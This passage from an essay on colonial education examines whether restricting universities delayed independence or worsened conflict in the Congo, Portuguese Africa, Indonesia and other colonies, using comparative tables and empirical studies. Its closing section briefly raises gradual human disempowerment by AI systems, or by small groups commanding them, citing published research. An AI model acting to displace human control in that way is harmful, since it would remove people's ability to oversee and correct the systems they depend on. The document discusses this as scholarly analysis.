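Educated leadership also failed to prevent two disasters. Under Sukarno the government printed money to cover its deficits, and by the mid-1960s inflation was running at about 600 percent a year. Hatta, who had studied economics, had resigned as vice-president in 1956, so the government did not have his help during the crisis. In 1965–66, as Suharto was taking power, the army and its civilian allies killed at least half a million people whom they accused of communism, including many schoolteachers. The Congo's lack of graduates is often given as part of the explanation for its violence, but Indonesia's graduates did not prevent killing on a larger scale than the Congo suffered in its first five years of independence.

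The idea that intellectuals restrain dictators also needs qualifying. Student protests helped bring down both Sukarno and Suharto, but Suharto lasted 31 years, and his economists worked for him. The Congo did have students and graduates who tried to resist. In 1969 Mobutu's soldiers shot dozens of students at a demonstration in the capital. Étienne Tshisekedi, the law graduate of 1961, first helped Mobutu build his ruling party and later led the opposition to him, for which Mobutu repeatedly jailed him. As Frankema says, there were too few such people, but Mobutu was also willing to kill them.

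Frankema accepts that a better education for leaders "does not automatically translate" into better economic policy, and compares Mobutu's failure to understand debt with Sukarno's failure to understand inflation. He finds it hard to say how much the two dictators' personal abilities explain the outcome, and he presents his counterfactual about the Congo only as a likelihood.

A supply of trained people let Suharto choose competent economic management, which would have been harder in the Congo, but it did not make him or any other ruler want it. The Philippines came out of colonial rule with far more schooling than Indonesia. Yet Ferdinand Marcos, a lawyer who ruled from 1965 to 1986 and employed capable economists, stole billions of dollars and left the country in a debt crisis.

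## Portuguese Africa: little schooling, leaders educated abroad, and late independence

Portugal's African colonies had very few schools and became independent about fifteen years later than most of their neighbours. Frankema puts enrolment in Portuguese Africa on the eve of the Second World War at 5.3 percent of children aged 5 to 14, against 18.2 percent in British Africa, and none of Portugal's African colonies had a university until the 1960s. The French colonies weaken the case that restricting education delays independence. Enrolment in French Africa was only 5.4 percent, yet nearly all of France's colonies south of the Sahara were independent by the end of 1960.

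### Rudimentary schools

From 1930 Mozambique had two kinds of primary school. As Cross explains in *The Political Economy of Colonial Education* (1987), government schools taught the Portuguese curriculum to whites, Asians, people of mixed race and *assimilados*, Africans the state accepted as having adopted Portuguese language and customs. Catholic missions taught most other Africans in "rudimentary" schools, which offered a three-year course leading to an examination for entry to an ordinary primary school. In 1954 the rudimentary schools had 180,000 pupils, of whom 3,000 took the examination and 2,500 passed.

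The examination was not the main obstacle, since most of those who took it passed. Pupils over 13 could not transfer, and rural areas had few places in ordinary primary schools. All subjects except religion were taught in Portuguese because a 1921 decree had banned African languages from the classroom, the opposite of Belgian policy in the Congo. The few Africans who got through the Portuguese system therefore shared a language with educated people from every other Portuguese colony. In 1950 Mozambique had only 4,555 assimilados in a population of about six million, and few of their children went to secondary school.

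Guinea-Bissau, a much smaller colony in West Africa, had even less schooling. Amílcar Cabral, who led its independence movement, told a London meeting in 1971 that before the war it had 2,000 schoolchildren, 45 mission schools that taught only the catechism, and 11 state schools for assimilados (quoted in Tricontinental's *The PAIGC’s Political Education for Liberation in Guinea-Bissau, 1963–74*, 2022). The first secondary school opened in 1959. Cabral was campaigning for support, so his figures may be too low. In Angola too, the colonial system let few Africans attend school, according to Bondo's *The History of Angolan Education 1930-1980*.

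In a pastoral letter of 1960, the cardinal patriarch of Lisbon wrote that the missions taught Africans reading, writing and arithmetic, "not to make 'doctors' of them". He wanted to keep them on the land and away from the towns, and said this served the colony's political and social security. Much of Africa was becoming independent by then, so the letter is better evidence of why Portugal kept the policy than of why Portugal adopted it.

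Economic motives probably mattered more at first. António Salazar, Portugal's dictator from the early 1930s to 1968, required the colonies to pay their own way. Cross also finds that Portugal kept skilled and semi-skilled colonial jobs for Europeans to relieve unemployment at home. The Dutch had needed Indonesian clerks because they could not send enough of their own people, but Portugal had plenty of poor citizens to send. In Portugal's African colonies, they did jobs that Africans in British colonies went to school to learn.

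### Cabral, Neto and Mondlane

Belgium barred nearly all Congolese from the metropole, but Portugal let students from its colonies attend its universities if they could afford it. Most of these students were the children of settlers or colonial officials. A few Africans attended with money from assimilado parents or help from missions, and some of them later led the independence movements.

Cabral was born in Guinea-Bissau in 1924 and went to secondary school in the Cape Verde islands, another Portuguese colony. He studied agronomy in Lisbon and then worked for the colonial government. In September 1956 he and others founded the PAIGC, the party that fought for the independence of both colonies. Agostinho Neto, the son of an Angolan Methodist pastor, studied medicine at Coimbra and Lisbon. The Portuguese police jailed him several times, and in 1962 he became leader of the MPLA, one of Angola's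 three main independence movements.

Eduardo Mondlane's education depended mostly on foreigners. Swiss Protestant missionaries in Mozambique helped him reach Lemana, a secondary school in South Africa. *Liberating Mission in Mozambique* (2014) reports that he arrived with a copy of *Os Lusíadas*, Portugal's national epic, and still thought of himself as Portuguese. South Africa's apartheid government forced him out of university in Johannesburg in 1949. He spent about a year at university in Lisbon, then moved to the United States, where he eventually earned a doctorate. He worked for the United Nations. A visit home in 1961 convinced him that only full independence would end colonial policies, and the next year he became the first president of FRELIMO, the Mozambique Liberation Front.

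Portugal had long suspected Protestant missionaries of "denationalizing the natives" and did not let them train teachers. Mondlane's career suggests these suspicions had some basis, though his book of poetry suggests the missionaries had not made him anti-Portuguese. Because Portugal kept its own education system so small, people it did not control educated Mondlane, who later opposed it.

### The House of Students of the Empire

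In Lisbon many colonial students met at the House of Students of the Empire, which the government had set up. Castelo's *A Casa dos Estudantes do Império* traces it to a club that settlers' sons from Angola started in the 1943–44 academic year. Students from other colonies began to form their own clubs. The regime disliked this because separate clubs contradicted its claim that the empire was a single nation and were harder to supervise. In 1944 the colonial minister had the clubs merge. By the end of 1945 the House had about 600 members in Lisbon and 116 at a branch in Coimbra.

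The House set up a clinic and a library in its first year and opened a canteen and a hostel in 1948, with subsidies from colonial governments, the colonial ministry and companies. The regime expected it to strengthen members' loyalty to the empire, but within two years most of the elected officers had joined the democratic opposition. Around 1950 members began to take a serious interest in African cultures and in independence. Vieira (2014), in *Carta a Muitos Amigos*, names Cabral, Neto and Mondlane among the students who took over the House after the war.

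The secret police kept a file on the House from 1946. In December 1952 the minister told Salazar that he had always wanted to get rid of the House, but that closing it would leave many students without support. The government put its own administrators in charge from 1952 to 1957 and again from December 1960 to July 1961. Members responded to the first takeover by refusing to join in anything except meals in the canteen.

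In 1961, after war began in Angola, about 120 students fled Portugal to join the independence movements, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2014). In a report of 4 July, police called the House the main recruiting centre in Lisbon. The government cut off the House's subsidies in January 1963 and closed it on 6 September 1965.

Much of what people know about the House comes from former members, who tend to remember it fondly. But the novelist Manuel dos Santos Lima remembered a rather reactionary place that reproduced the racial divisions of the colonies. Surveys of members' finances found monthly allowances ranging from 600 to 3,500 escudos, with black students receiving the least. According to one history that Castelo cites, black students arrived in larger numbers only in 1958 or 1959. The police report is better evidence of the House's political importance than the memoirs are,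 because the police had no wish to celebrate it. Students also organised elsewhere. Tricontinental describes secret study groups that met in the Lisbon home of a family from São Tomé.

Portugal created university courses in Angola and Mozambique by a decree of 21 August 1962. The Angolan higher education ministry, MESCTI, treats the decree as the start of higher education in both countries, although Angola's Catholic seminary had offered higher studies since 1958. Teaching under the decree began in Luanda, Angola's capital, in 1963, and the courses became full universities in 1968. Settlers had wanted their children to be able to study without leaving home, and their children took most of the places. The war had also given the government a reason to keep students away from Lisbon. Castelo notes that the number of colonial students in Portugal was falling sharply by the time the House closed.

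### The liberation movements' schools

The PAIGC began fighting in January 1963 and soon controlled parts of the countryside, where it opened schools. Tricontinental gives the party's own figures.

| Year | Schools | Pupils | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 50 | 4,000 | – |
| 1965–66 | 127 | 13,361 | 191 |
| 1966–67 | 159 | 14,386 | 220 |
| 1973 | 164 | 14,531 | 258 |

About a third of the pupils in 1973 were girls. Teachers held classes under trees, in huts made of branches, to hide from Portuguese aircraft. The school system almost stopped growing after 1967, perhaps partly because of Cabral's caution. In 1964 he had told the party not to overcrowd its schools or open any that it might later have to close.

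The party also sent students abroad on scholarships, mostly from communist countries but also from the United States. By 1973 it counted 36 people it had put through university and 46 with higher technical training, and 422 more were studying abroad. Guinea-Bissau had perhaps half a million people. If the count is right, a guerrilla movement there had produced more graduates in ten years than the whole Congo had in 1960, even by the highest estimate.

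In Mozambique, FRELIMO's village schools covered the first two years of primary education and had tens of thousands of pupils by the end of the war. Regional schools taught the next two years, sometimes with one teacher for 300 children. Pupils had to go to Tanzania for secondary school. *The Pedagogy of Revolution* (2009) examines the tensions between young Mozambicans and party elders at FRELIMO's secondary school in Dar es Salaam. Many students hoped to go on to foreign universities, while the leaders wanted them to serve in the war. Silva and Rezende point out that the MPLA also opened schools and taught literacy in areas of Angola it had taken from the Portuguese.

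Portugal expanded its own schools during the war, partly to win Africans over. It preferred to offer schooling and medical care in "protected villages", where soldiers and militias could watch the residents.

### Why Portugal stayed until 1974

Little schooling probably did slow the growth of mass politics. *Decolonization in Portuguese Africa* (Oliveira 2017) lists widespread literacy, large towns and some political freedom among the conditions for mass movements that most of these colonies lacked. But the demand for independence did not come especially late. Cabral founded the PAIGC in the same summer and autumn that Congolese évolués were debating their first manifestos. Angolans rebelled in early 1961, months after the Congo's independence, which helped to inspire them. Some of these rebels were peasants in a cotton-growing district, whose opposition to forced labour did not depend on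 educated leaders.

The main difference was the colonial power's response. Belgium gave in within about a year of the Léopoldville riots, partly because its voters would not have supported a war. Portugal fought for thirteen years. Salazar's regime did not allow free debate on the cost of the empire, and Salazar feared that reform in Africa would encourage demands for reform at home. His allies, the United States and Britain, were also somewhat tolerant because they wanted to use the Azores, Portuguese islands in the Atlantic, as a military staging post.

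In 1963 the American envoy George Ball offered Salazar a plan for leaving Africa over ten years. International institutions would pay, and Portugal would train "trustworthy" local elites to take over. Salazar refused. He told a colleague that Portugal, unlike Britain and France, was too poor to keep its influence in Africa once it gave up political control. The plan explicitly made training Africans to govern part of decolonisation, and Salazar rejected both. It therefore makes more sense here to see the small educated class as a result of Portugal's refusal to leave than as the reason for it.

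The war was expensive. Portugal spent 45 percent of its state budget on defence in 1970, and in 1974, with fewer than nine million people, it had 149,000 troops in the colonies. It also recruited Africans. By Oliveira's figures, Portugal had 27,800 African soldiers in Angola in 1973, compared with 10,000 to 15,000 guerrillas, and a similar numerical advantage in Mozambique.

The PAIGC came closest to defeating the Portuguese army, even though Guinea-Bissau had the fewest schools. Angola had had a small educated African class since the nineteenth century, but its nationalists did worst, largely because they spent more time fighting one another than fighting Portugal. This suggests that scarce education was not what held the movements back, but the two countries also differed in other ways that complicate the comparison. Guinea-Bissau was tiny, had few settlers and bordered two countries that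 sheltered the guerrillas, while Portugal fought much harder for Angola's oil, minerals and coffee.

On 25 April 1974 junior officers who saw no end to the war overthrew Marcelo Caetano, Salazar's successor. General António de Spínola, the new head of state, wanted referendums that might have kept the colonies in a Portuguese-speaking community. The officers behind the coup sided with the guerrillas in demanding direct talks on independence, and by late July Spínola had to accept independence. Portugal recognised Guinea-Bissau in September 1974, and the other four colonies became independent between June and November 1975.

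Portugal failed to keep some Africans from getting a higher education, and their education therefore probably brought independence forward. Graduates such as Cabral and Mondlane built the organisations that wore the army down, although both were assassinated before the coup. If these graduates had never gone to university, other people would surely have rebelled, as Angolan peasants did, but perhaps not for so long or in three colonies at once. The same small group of graduates might have won independence in the 1960s if Portugal had been a democracy.

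### The settlers leave

Angola had about 335,000 white settlers in 1974 and Mozambique between 200,000 and 250,000. Most left within two years, and about 550,000 people moved from Africa to Portugal. In Mozambique, some settlers attempted a coup in September 1974 to stop the handover to FRELIMO. Many others left because of the violence that followed and FRELIMO's plans for a state-run economy. Settlers in Angola fled a civil war.

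The departing Portuguese settlers took most of Mozambique's skills with them. Johnston, in *Education in Mocambique 1975-84*, a review for the Swedish aid agency, reports that settlers had held almost every skilled and white-collar job, including those in the civil service. He quotes a FRELIMO official as saying, "To sell matches in this country you had to be Portuguese." About nine in ten Mozambicans could not read. Departing owners wrecked machinery, killed livestock and drove vehicles over the border, and national output fell by as much as 20 percent between 1973 and 1975. Johnston openly supported FRELIMO and may have blamed sabotage too much, but the loss of staff is not in doubt.

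FRELIMO had to promote people who were underqualified or inexperienced, and it hired foreign professionals on two-year contracts. The shortage of trained people also damaged its later plans. It put much of its investment into huge state farms, and in 1983 the party's congress decided that these were too large for the available managers to run. Better-trained managers might have coped. But the congress also admitted that the government had neglected family farms, where output had fallen, and that neglect was a political choice.

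### Missing skills and civil war

The order of events in Angola makes it unlikely that a lack of trained staff caused the civil war. In January 1975, Portugal and the three independence movements signed the Alvor Agreement, which provided for elections. Two of the movements, the MPLA and the FNLA, had been preparing to fight since late 1974, and fighting broke out within weeks of the agreement, while Portugal was still formally in charge and many settlers were still there. Cuba and the Soviet Union backed the MPLA. Zaire (the former Congo), the United States and China helped the FNLA, and South Africa and the United States helped UNITA. Cuban troops and Soviet support enabled the MPLA to keep the capital just before independence on 11 November. The war lasted, with interruptions, until 2002.

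Mozambique had one dominant movement and no civil war at first, so the effect of lacking skilled workers is easier to isolate there. Output fell steeply as the settlers left, but official figures that Johnston cites show it grew by 11.6 percent from 1977 to 1981, about as fast as the population. It then fell 7 percent in a single year amid drought, worsening trade prices and an insurgency. Rhodesia first supported the insurgents, later known as RENAMO, and South Africa took over from about 1980. Mozambique partly recovered from losing nearly all its trained workers, at least by its government's figures, but it could not withstand a war as well. The war lasted until 1992 and destroyed about half the rural primary schools.

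Guinea-Bissau also had very few trained people at independence. Its new rulers executed Africans who had fought for Portugal, and its economy did badly, but it had no civil war until 1998. It started with a single dominant movement and no neighbour determined to bring down its government.

Schooling may still have influenced who fought whom. Many of the MPLA's leaders came from Angola's small educated urban class, while the FNLA and UNITA presented themselves as closer to African tradition. In Mozambique, the number of southern assimilados in FRELIMO's leadership caused resentment within the movement. Wider access to secondary school might have produced leaders from more regions and eased some of this rivalry, but it would not necessarily have made them more willing to share power. Jonas Savimbi had studied in Lisbon and Switzerland, yet he led UNITA and kept the Angolan war going until soldiers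 killed him in 2002.

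## What the cases show together about delay and disorder

If keeping people out of universities delayed independence, colonies with few graduates should have become independent later than similar colonies with many. If it made independence more violent, the colonies with few graduates should also have had worse conflicts afterwards. Neither pattern shows up clearly, though a clear result was unlikely with so few countries.

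### Ten colonies compared

The table adds two British colonies, Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) and Bechuanaland (now Botswana), which had very few graduates and fairly calm transfers of power. "First university" means the first institution set up to teach students to degree level, whatever its name. A mass party is one that sought self-government and recruited well beyond the educated minority. The last column covers violence inside the country in the five years after independence.

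| Colony | First university | Graduates at independence | First mass party | Independence | Transfer of power | Conflict within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1908 | Not established | Wafd (Zaghlul's party), 1919 | 1922, with British troops remaining | British declaration after a revolt | Assassinations, no civil war |
| Netherlands Indies | 1920 | Not established | Sarekat Islam (Muslim), 1912 | Declared 1945, recognised 1949 | Four-year war | The war itself, internal revolts |
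| India | 1857 | Many thousands | Congress, from about 1920 | 1947 | Negotiation and partition | Partition killings, war over Kashmir |
| Sudan | 1951 | Not established | Two rival parties, mid-1940s | 1956 | Negotiation | Southern revolt, army coup |
| Belgian Congo | 1954 | About 15 to 30 | ABAKO and the MNC, late 1950s | 1960 | Negotiation, about four months' notice | Mutiny, secessions, rebellion |
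| Tanganyika | 1961 | Not established | TANU, 1954 | 1961 | Elections and negotiation | Brief army mutiny |
| Botswana | None of its own | About 22 by the usual count | Bechuanaland People's Party, 1960 | 1966 | Elections and negotiation | None |
| Guinea-Bissau | None | 36 by the PAIGC's own count | PAIGC, 1956 | 1974 | Guerrilla war, then a coup in Lisbon | Executions, no civil war |
| Mozambique | 1962–63 | Not established | FRELIMO, 1962 | 1975 | Guerrilla war, then a coup in Lisbon | Foreign-backed insurgency |
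| Angola | 1963 | Not established | MPLA, 1956 | 1975 | Guerrilla war, then a coup in Lisbon | Civil war with foreign troops |

Good counts of graduates are scarce. Even for the Congo, the most famous case, published figures ranged from 8 to 31 until Mantels checked the diplomas. Simson (2025) notes in *Elite Persistence in Africa* that scholars studied the elites of new African states closely in the 1960s and 1970s but dropped the subject in the 1980s and 1990s, which may partly explain the lack of good counts.

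Raw numbers of graduates are also misleading because the colonies' populations differed so much. The usual figure for Botswana is as uncertain as the Congolese ones, but if it is roughly right, Botswana, with little more than half a million people, had about 40 graduates per million. That was more than ten times the rate in the Congo, which had fewer than three per million, though people often treat the two as equally short of graduates.

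### Few graduates and the date of independence

Comparing colonies that had the same ruler removes some of the largest differences between them. France's colonies south of the Sahara give the clearest result. Senegal had the William Ponty school and, from 1957, a university in Dakar, while Niger and Chad had very little schooling beyond primary school. All three became independent in the summer of 1960.

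They moved together because Paris had made them all the same offer in 1958. Weiss thinks de Gaulle meant it to undermine the more radical nationalist parties. Only Guinea chose immediate independence in the referendum that followed. Its leader, Ahmed Sékou Touré, was a trade unionist with little formal schooling. Léopold Senghor of Senegal, who had studied at the Sorbonne, was more patient in that vote and campaigned to stay with France for the time being.

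British Africa had a wider spread of dates, but they do not follow the founding of colleges.

| Colony | First degree-level college | Independence or majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 1951 | January 1956 |
| Gold Coast (Ghana) | 1948 | March 1957 |
| Nigeria | 1948 | October 1960 |
| Sierra Leone | 1876 | April 1961 |
| Tanganyika | 1961 | December 1961 |
| Botswana | None of its own | September 1966 |
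| Southern Rhodesia (Zimbabwe) | 1957 | April 1980 |

Students in Sierra Leone could take degrees 85 years before students in Tanganyika, yet Sierra Leone became independent less than eight months earlier. Southern Rhodesia was the last to become independent even though, by Frankema's figures, it was one of the few African colonies with more than a fifth of its children in school before the Second World War. Its white settlers had taken control of the government and fought to keep it. Botswana does fit the delay argument, but it was also poor and thinly populated, and for decades Britain had expected to hand it to South Africa.

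The argument fits the British Empire as a whole better. India had had universities since 1857 and Burma since 1920, and Britain left both in 1947–48, years before it left any African colony except Egypt. But the war had also exhausted Britain, and it had already promised India self-government. Once India was independent, Britain had much less reason to keep Burma.

Portugal's colonies all became independent within about fourteen months of one another, after the coup in Lisbon. Guinea-Bissau, which had the fewest schools, was first.

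A much larger comparison also points to causes outside the colonies. Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, found that the rate at which Western colonies became independent varied greatly from one historical period to another but hardly at all with a colony's age. If colonies became independent once they had enough schools, towns and newspapers, one would expect a higher rate among older colonies. Strang attributes the changes over time partly to the presence or absence of a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial ideas, and the spread of independence from one colony to the next. This is only indirect evidence about education, since a colony's age is a poor guide to its schooling. Sierra Leone and the Congo's river ports had both had contact with Europeans for centuries, but their schooling differed greatly.

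In *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, a chapter first printed in 1994, Strang looks for the cause in the metropole. He argues that a state whose own citizens have broad political and social rights gets into difficulty with its colonies because it will not give colonial subjects the same rights, yet finds it distasteful to crush movements built on its own political ideas. This fits Belgium's quick surrender in 1960 and Portugal's long war under a dictatorship, though Strang's statistics cover only Britain and France. It also leaves a role for schooling, because colonial subjects had to learn those ideas somewhere.

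Graduates from one colony clearly influenced others, but all these comparisons assume they affected only their own. Lumumba hardened his demands after a conference in Ghana, whose leader had studied in the United States. Educated West Africans may have helped persuade France to grant all its colonies independence, including Chad. If so, the shared date of 1960 rules out the idea that each colony became independent once it had enough graduates of its own, but graduates across the continent could still have affected the timing. Belgian policy may have failed to delay the Congo's independence because graduates from other countries had already made independence seem normal.

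Schooling was also sometimes a response to politics, as when Britain founded its African university colleges in the late 1940s. In *The Indigenous Origins of Colonial Education*, Zaw (2023) finds a much earlier example below university level. Using records from 33 districts of Burma between 1901 and 1920, Zaw argues that the British replaced Buddhist monastery schools with schools under firmer state control where local education and resistance to British rule were both high. Anyone who later compared those districts might wrongly conclude that government schools had caused the resistance, when it was part of the reason the British introduced them.

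The claim that restricting universities delayed independence is weak for any single colony after 1945, because by then a decision in London, Paris or Lisbon could free a colony with almost no graduates. The claim is harder to judge for the decades before the war, when there was no wave of decolonization and an independence movement had to rely more on its own people.

### Calm transfers with few graduates

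Tanganyika's university college opened in October 1961, two months before independence, with only a law faculty. Julius Nyerere, who led the main party, TANU, had a degree from Edinburgh, but few of his colleagues had been to university. The usual account of the Congo implies that Tanganyika should have been in serious trouble.

Tanganyika had several advantages that had little to do with graduates. TANU had won nearly every seat in the elections before independence, so it had no strong rival. Swahili gave much of the country a common language. Britain had agreed to leave without a fight, and many British officials stayed on to work for the new government.

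Tanganyika's army mutinied in January 1964 over pay and its British officers, much the same grievance the Force Publique had had. But Nyerere asked Britain for help, British marines landed, and the mutiny ended within a week. Belgium, by contrast, had sent its troops to the Congo uninvited. Tanganyika also had no rich province like Katanga, where foreign companies were ready to support a breakaway.

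Botswana's transfer of power was even calmer. Its first president, Seretse Khama, was heir to the country's largest chiefdom and had studied at Oxford, so he had both traditional and modern authority. His government kept British officials in their posts until it had experienced citizens to replace them. The country also had no army until 1977, so a mutiny was impossible.

Tanganyika and Botswana show that a shortage of graduates did not have to end in collapse. They are less useful for deciding whether the shortage made a collapse worse. In both countries, foreigners went on doing the jobs that local people had not trained for. The shortage was most dangerous where foreigners left suddenly, as they did in the Congo, Angola and Mozambique. Trained local staff helped protect a country against such departures, and Tanganyika and Botswana were lucky to need little of that protection.

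### Many graduates and violence

India had far more graduates than any other colony in the table and, at partition, some of the worst killing. In Burma, students at Rangoon University led strikes against British rule in 1920 and 1936, and several of the country's first leaders came out of the university's student union. Burma became independent in January 1948 and was fighting communist and ethnic revolts within about a year.

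Nigeria shows how much the comparison depends on the cut-off date. It had thousands of graduates, and in a table that stopped five years after independence it would appear tense but fairly successful. The first military coup came three months after that cut-off, in January 1966, followed by massacres and a civil war from 1967 to 1970 that killed perhaps a million people or more. Odumegwu Ojukwu, who led the attempt to secede, had an Oxford degree. For the Congo, the same five-year limit would include the mutiny, the secessions and the rebellion of 1964, but not Mobutu's coup of November 1965.

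In each of the most violent cases, the colonial power left a dispute unresolved over who would rule or which territory would belong to which state. Outside backers then made several of these conflicts worse. Graduates could run a ministry, but they were as likely as anyone else to take sides in these disputes.

In a working paper for V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, Lee and Paine compare each territory with itself before and after independence, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as geography. Democracy rose sharply in the last years of colonial rule, when colonies gained some autonomy. Internal conflict, government revenue and income showed no systematic change at independence, so the Congo's collapse was not typical of newly independent countries. This result is not direct evidence about graduates, and an average of no change could easily include a few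 disasters among many quiet transfers of power.

### Early pupils in colonial Benin

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because the people compared lived under the same ruler and became independent on the same day. Wantchekon, Klašnja and Novta (2014), in *Education and Human Capital Externalities*, traced the first two intakes of pupils at four schools in central and northern Benin, then the French colony of Dahomey. The schools opened between 1895 and 1922 in places that had never had a European-style school.

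The study depends on the claim that chance largely decided who went to school. Missionaries and officials knew very little about the area, and parents knew very little about the value of schooling. At Zagnanado the missionaries settled on the left bank of a river, and their diary gives no reason for choosing it over the right bank. The researchers compared the pupils with unschooled people of the same generation in the same villages, and with people in villages 7 to 20 kilometres away, too far for a child to walk to class.

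| | Pupils | Unschooled, village with a school | Unschooled, village without a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 14.3% | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| Spoke French | 95.5% | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| Belonged to a political party | 42.5% | 10.7% | 5.0% |

The researchers estimate that going to school raised the chance of joining a party by about 32 percentage points and the chance of standing for election by about 12 points, though only 12 people in the sample stood. One of the first pupils at Zagnanado, Donou Marc, became president of the local traditional court. A colonial administrator described him as a deceptive, anti-French troublemaker.

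Nearly all the pupils in the Benin study had only a primary education. About one in ten completed secondary school, and none went to university. A government that feared political activity therefore had some reason to worry about primary schools, which Belgium built all over the Congo. Language may be the important difference between the two cases, since almost every pupil in the Benin study learned French, while most Congolese children left school before learning it.

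Joining a party was not the same as opposing French rule, since some parties in French Africa after 1945 worked closely with the administration. The evidence also comes largely from relatives and neighbours, whom the team interviewed decades later. The team used 289 main informants and 325 others to check their answers, and had party information for only 73 pupils. *What Schooling Did*, a comment from Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies (CSAE), adds that these pupils benefited from having very rare skills, so the effects may be close to the maximum. If rarity made the first educated people so prominent, a colony with thousands of graduates might have gained much less political activity from each one.

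### A scholarship experiment in Kenya

An experiment removes the doubt about who was chosen. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) mentions the Belgian restrictions in Africa as an example of rulers expecting education to have political effects, then tests for such effects among girls in Busia, a poor district of western Kenya. In 2001 a Dutch charity announced a scholarship competition in 34 randomly chosen primary schools, with 35 others as the comparison group. Girls who scored in the top 15 percent won awards worth about $38 over two years.

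Girls with little chance of a prize also did better in tests, which suggests that most of the effect came from competing rather than from winning. Four to five years later the researchers surveyed 1,387 of the girls, by then aged 17 to 21. The programme had raised the share who reached secondary school by nearly nine percentage points, from about 30 percent in the comparison schools.

It had also made them less deferential. They knew more about politics and were less satisfied with Kenya's government, economy and democracy. They were less likely to accept that men could beat their wives and children. But they were no more interested in public affairs, no more likely to say they would vote and no more active in community groups. The share who thought violence was sometimes necessary in politics rose by about six percentage points, from 23 percent. This result is shaky, because a measure that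 also took account of how strongly the girls felt showed no statistically significant change.

This looks a lot like the discontent that colonial officials feared, but it appeared among teenage girls in an independent country with competitive elections, after a modest improvement in their schooling. The survey recorded opinions, not actions. It cannot show whether a few hundred Congolese lawyers would have started an uprising or prevented one.

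The study suggests one way historical comparisons can mislead. Among girls in the comparison schools, those with higher test scores were only slightly less satisfied with authority. The experiment implied an effect about six times as large, although with a wide margin of error. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap to selection. Kenyan schools were strict, with corporal punishment and little tolerance of argument, so children who disliked authority tended to leave early. Those who stayed were already obedient, which hid much of schooling's effect on their attitudes.

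Colonial schools may also have selected for obedience, since missionary inspectors in the Congo chose the candidates for secondary school. The docility of a group of graduates, such as Freetown's respectable professionals, might therefore be due more to who got in than to what they learned.

The researchers suspect that the Kenyan girls did not become more politically active because they saw little chance of changing anything by democratic means. Henn, Larreguy Arbesu and Schmidt-Padilla (2026) offer some support for this in *Missionary Activity, Education, and Long-Run Political Development*, a study across Africa. They use differences in exposure to Catholic missionaries that they consider close to random. Exposure brought lasting gains in education. In partly democratic countries with some open competition, the people who had benefited were also more politically engaged, more supportive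 of democratic institutions and more disappointed with how their leaders ran them. How far education led to political engagement depended on the regime, much as Coleman had argued in 1954.

### Regions with schools and regions with soldiers

Schooling had a more lasting effect on who held power after independence. In *Colonial Education, Political Elites, and Regional Political Inequality in Africa*, Ricart-Huguet (2021) collected the birthplaces of most of the roughly 5,000 people who served as cabinet ministers in 16 former British and French colonies from 1960 to 2010. Some districts supplied far more ministers than their share of the population. Saint-Louis, an old centre of schooling in Senegal, had less than 2 percent of the population but 14 percent of the years served by ministers. No Senegalese president came from Saint-Louis, so favouritism towards a leader's home region cannot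 explain the difference.

Districts with more teachers and missionaries in the colonial period later had more ministers, while colonial spending on infrastructure or health made no such difference. Ricart-Huguet traces this to the colonial civil service, which hired Africans who could read and count. These men learned how to run an organisation, and some moved into the late colonial assemblies and then into government. *Leader selection and why it matters* finds that the heads of 11 African countries also tended to come from regions with more colonial schooling.

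The pattern almost disappears under military governments. People from districts with few schools tended to join the army, so a coup could bring a different part of the country to power. Idi Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971, filled his cabinet with people from his home region of West Nile. This suggests that schooling can cause disorder in a way that a national count of graduates would miss. A colony might have plenty of educated people and still be unstable if they all came from one region and its soldiers came from another. In the Sudan, the gap between the north and the south was more dangerous than the overall shortage of graduates.

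Colonial governments and missions did not place schools at random, though. Ricart-Huguet, in *The Origins of Colonial Investments in Former British and French Africa*, emphasises the commercial origins of these inequalities in where schools were built. Schools clustered around places that had traded with Europeans before colonial rule, often natural harbours. Families there may have had money and connections that would have helped them into politics even without the schools. That explanation is less likely given the finding that schools mattered and other public spending did not, but it remains possible.

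What people studied may matter as well as how much. *Making Tradition Great Again* (Vo 2025), a conference paper, compares two French colonies. The paper links Confucian village schooling in Vietnam to persistent violent rebellion in the countryside, and Islamic schooling in Senegal to more peaceful protest among urban workers. Both kinds of school were older than French rule and largely outside the system that officials were trying to limit. With only two countries, however, it is very hard to separate the effect of the schools from that of other differences, including Vietnam's occupation by Japan and its border with China.

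### Why universities are harder to study

The most carefully designed studies provide the least evidence about universities. The pupils in Benin never reached university, the Kenyan experiment mainly affected entry to secondary school, and the research on ministers measures primary schooling by counting teachers and missionaries. Recent work often has other aims. *The Colonial Legacy of Education* (2025), for example, shows that Tunisian districts with higher enrolment in 1931 still had higher literacy in 1984, but it does not cover independence or conflict.

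The effects of a colonial university are harder to isolate than those of a village school. Researchers can compare a village that had a school with one that did not, because most pupils lived within walking distance. A colonial university took students from the whole territory and sent them to jobs all over it, so no district was left unaffected for comparison. Because most colonies had one university or none, researchers can only compare whole colonies, which also differed in their rulers, settlers, armies and neighbours.

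Records of who applied would help more than another count of graduates. If the marks from the Congo's selective entrance examinations survive, a historian could compare boys who narrowly got in with boys who narrowly missed, and follow both groups through the crisis of 1960. That would show how advanced schooling affected the careers and politics of individual Congolese, though not what the country would have been like with several thousand more graduates.

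## How far colonial restriction is a precedent for AI control over human learning

Some researchers worry that people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to a small group commanding those systems, and also lose the knowledge needed to regain control. The one useful precedent from the colonial cases is that governments that could get skilled work from outsiders tended to educate fewer of their subjects. AI could supply such work in enormous quantities. But colonial officials limited schooling on purpose, whereas the evidence about AI so far mostly concerns people who fail to learn because a machine does the work for them.

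### The worry about losing control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human work and cooperation. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and strikes, votes and consumer choices lose much of their force. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, because companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to competitors that do not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which people give up control through many small decisions that each save time or money.

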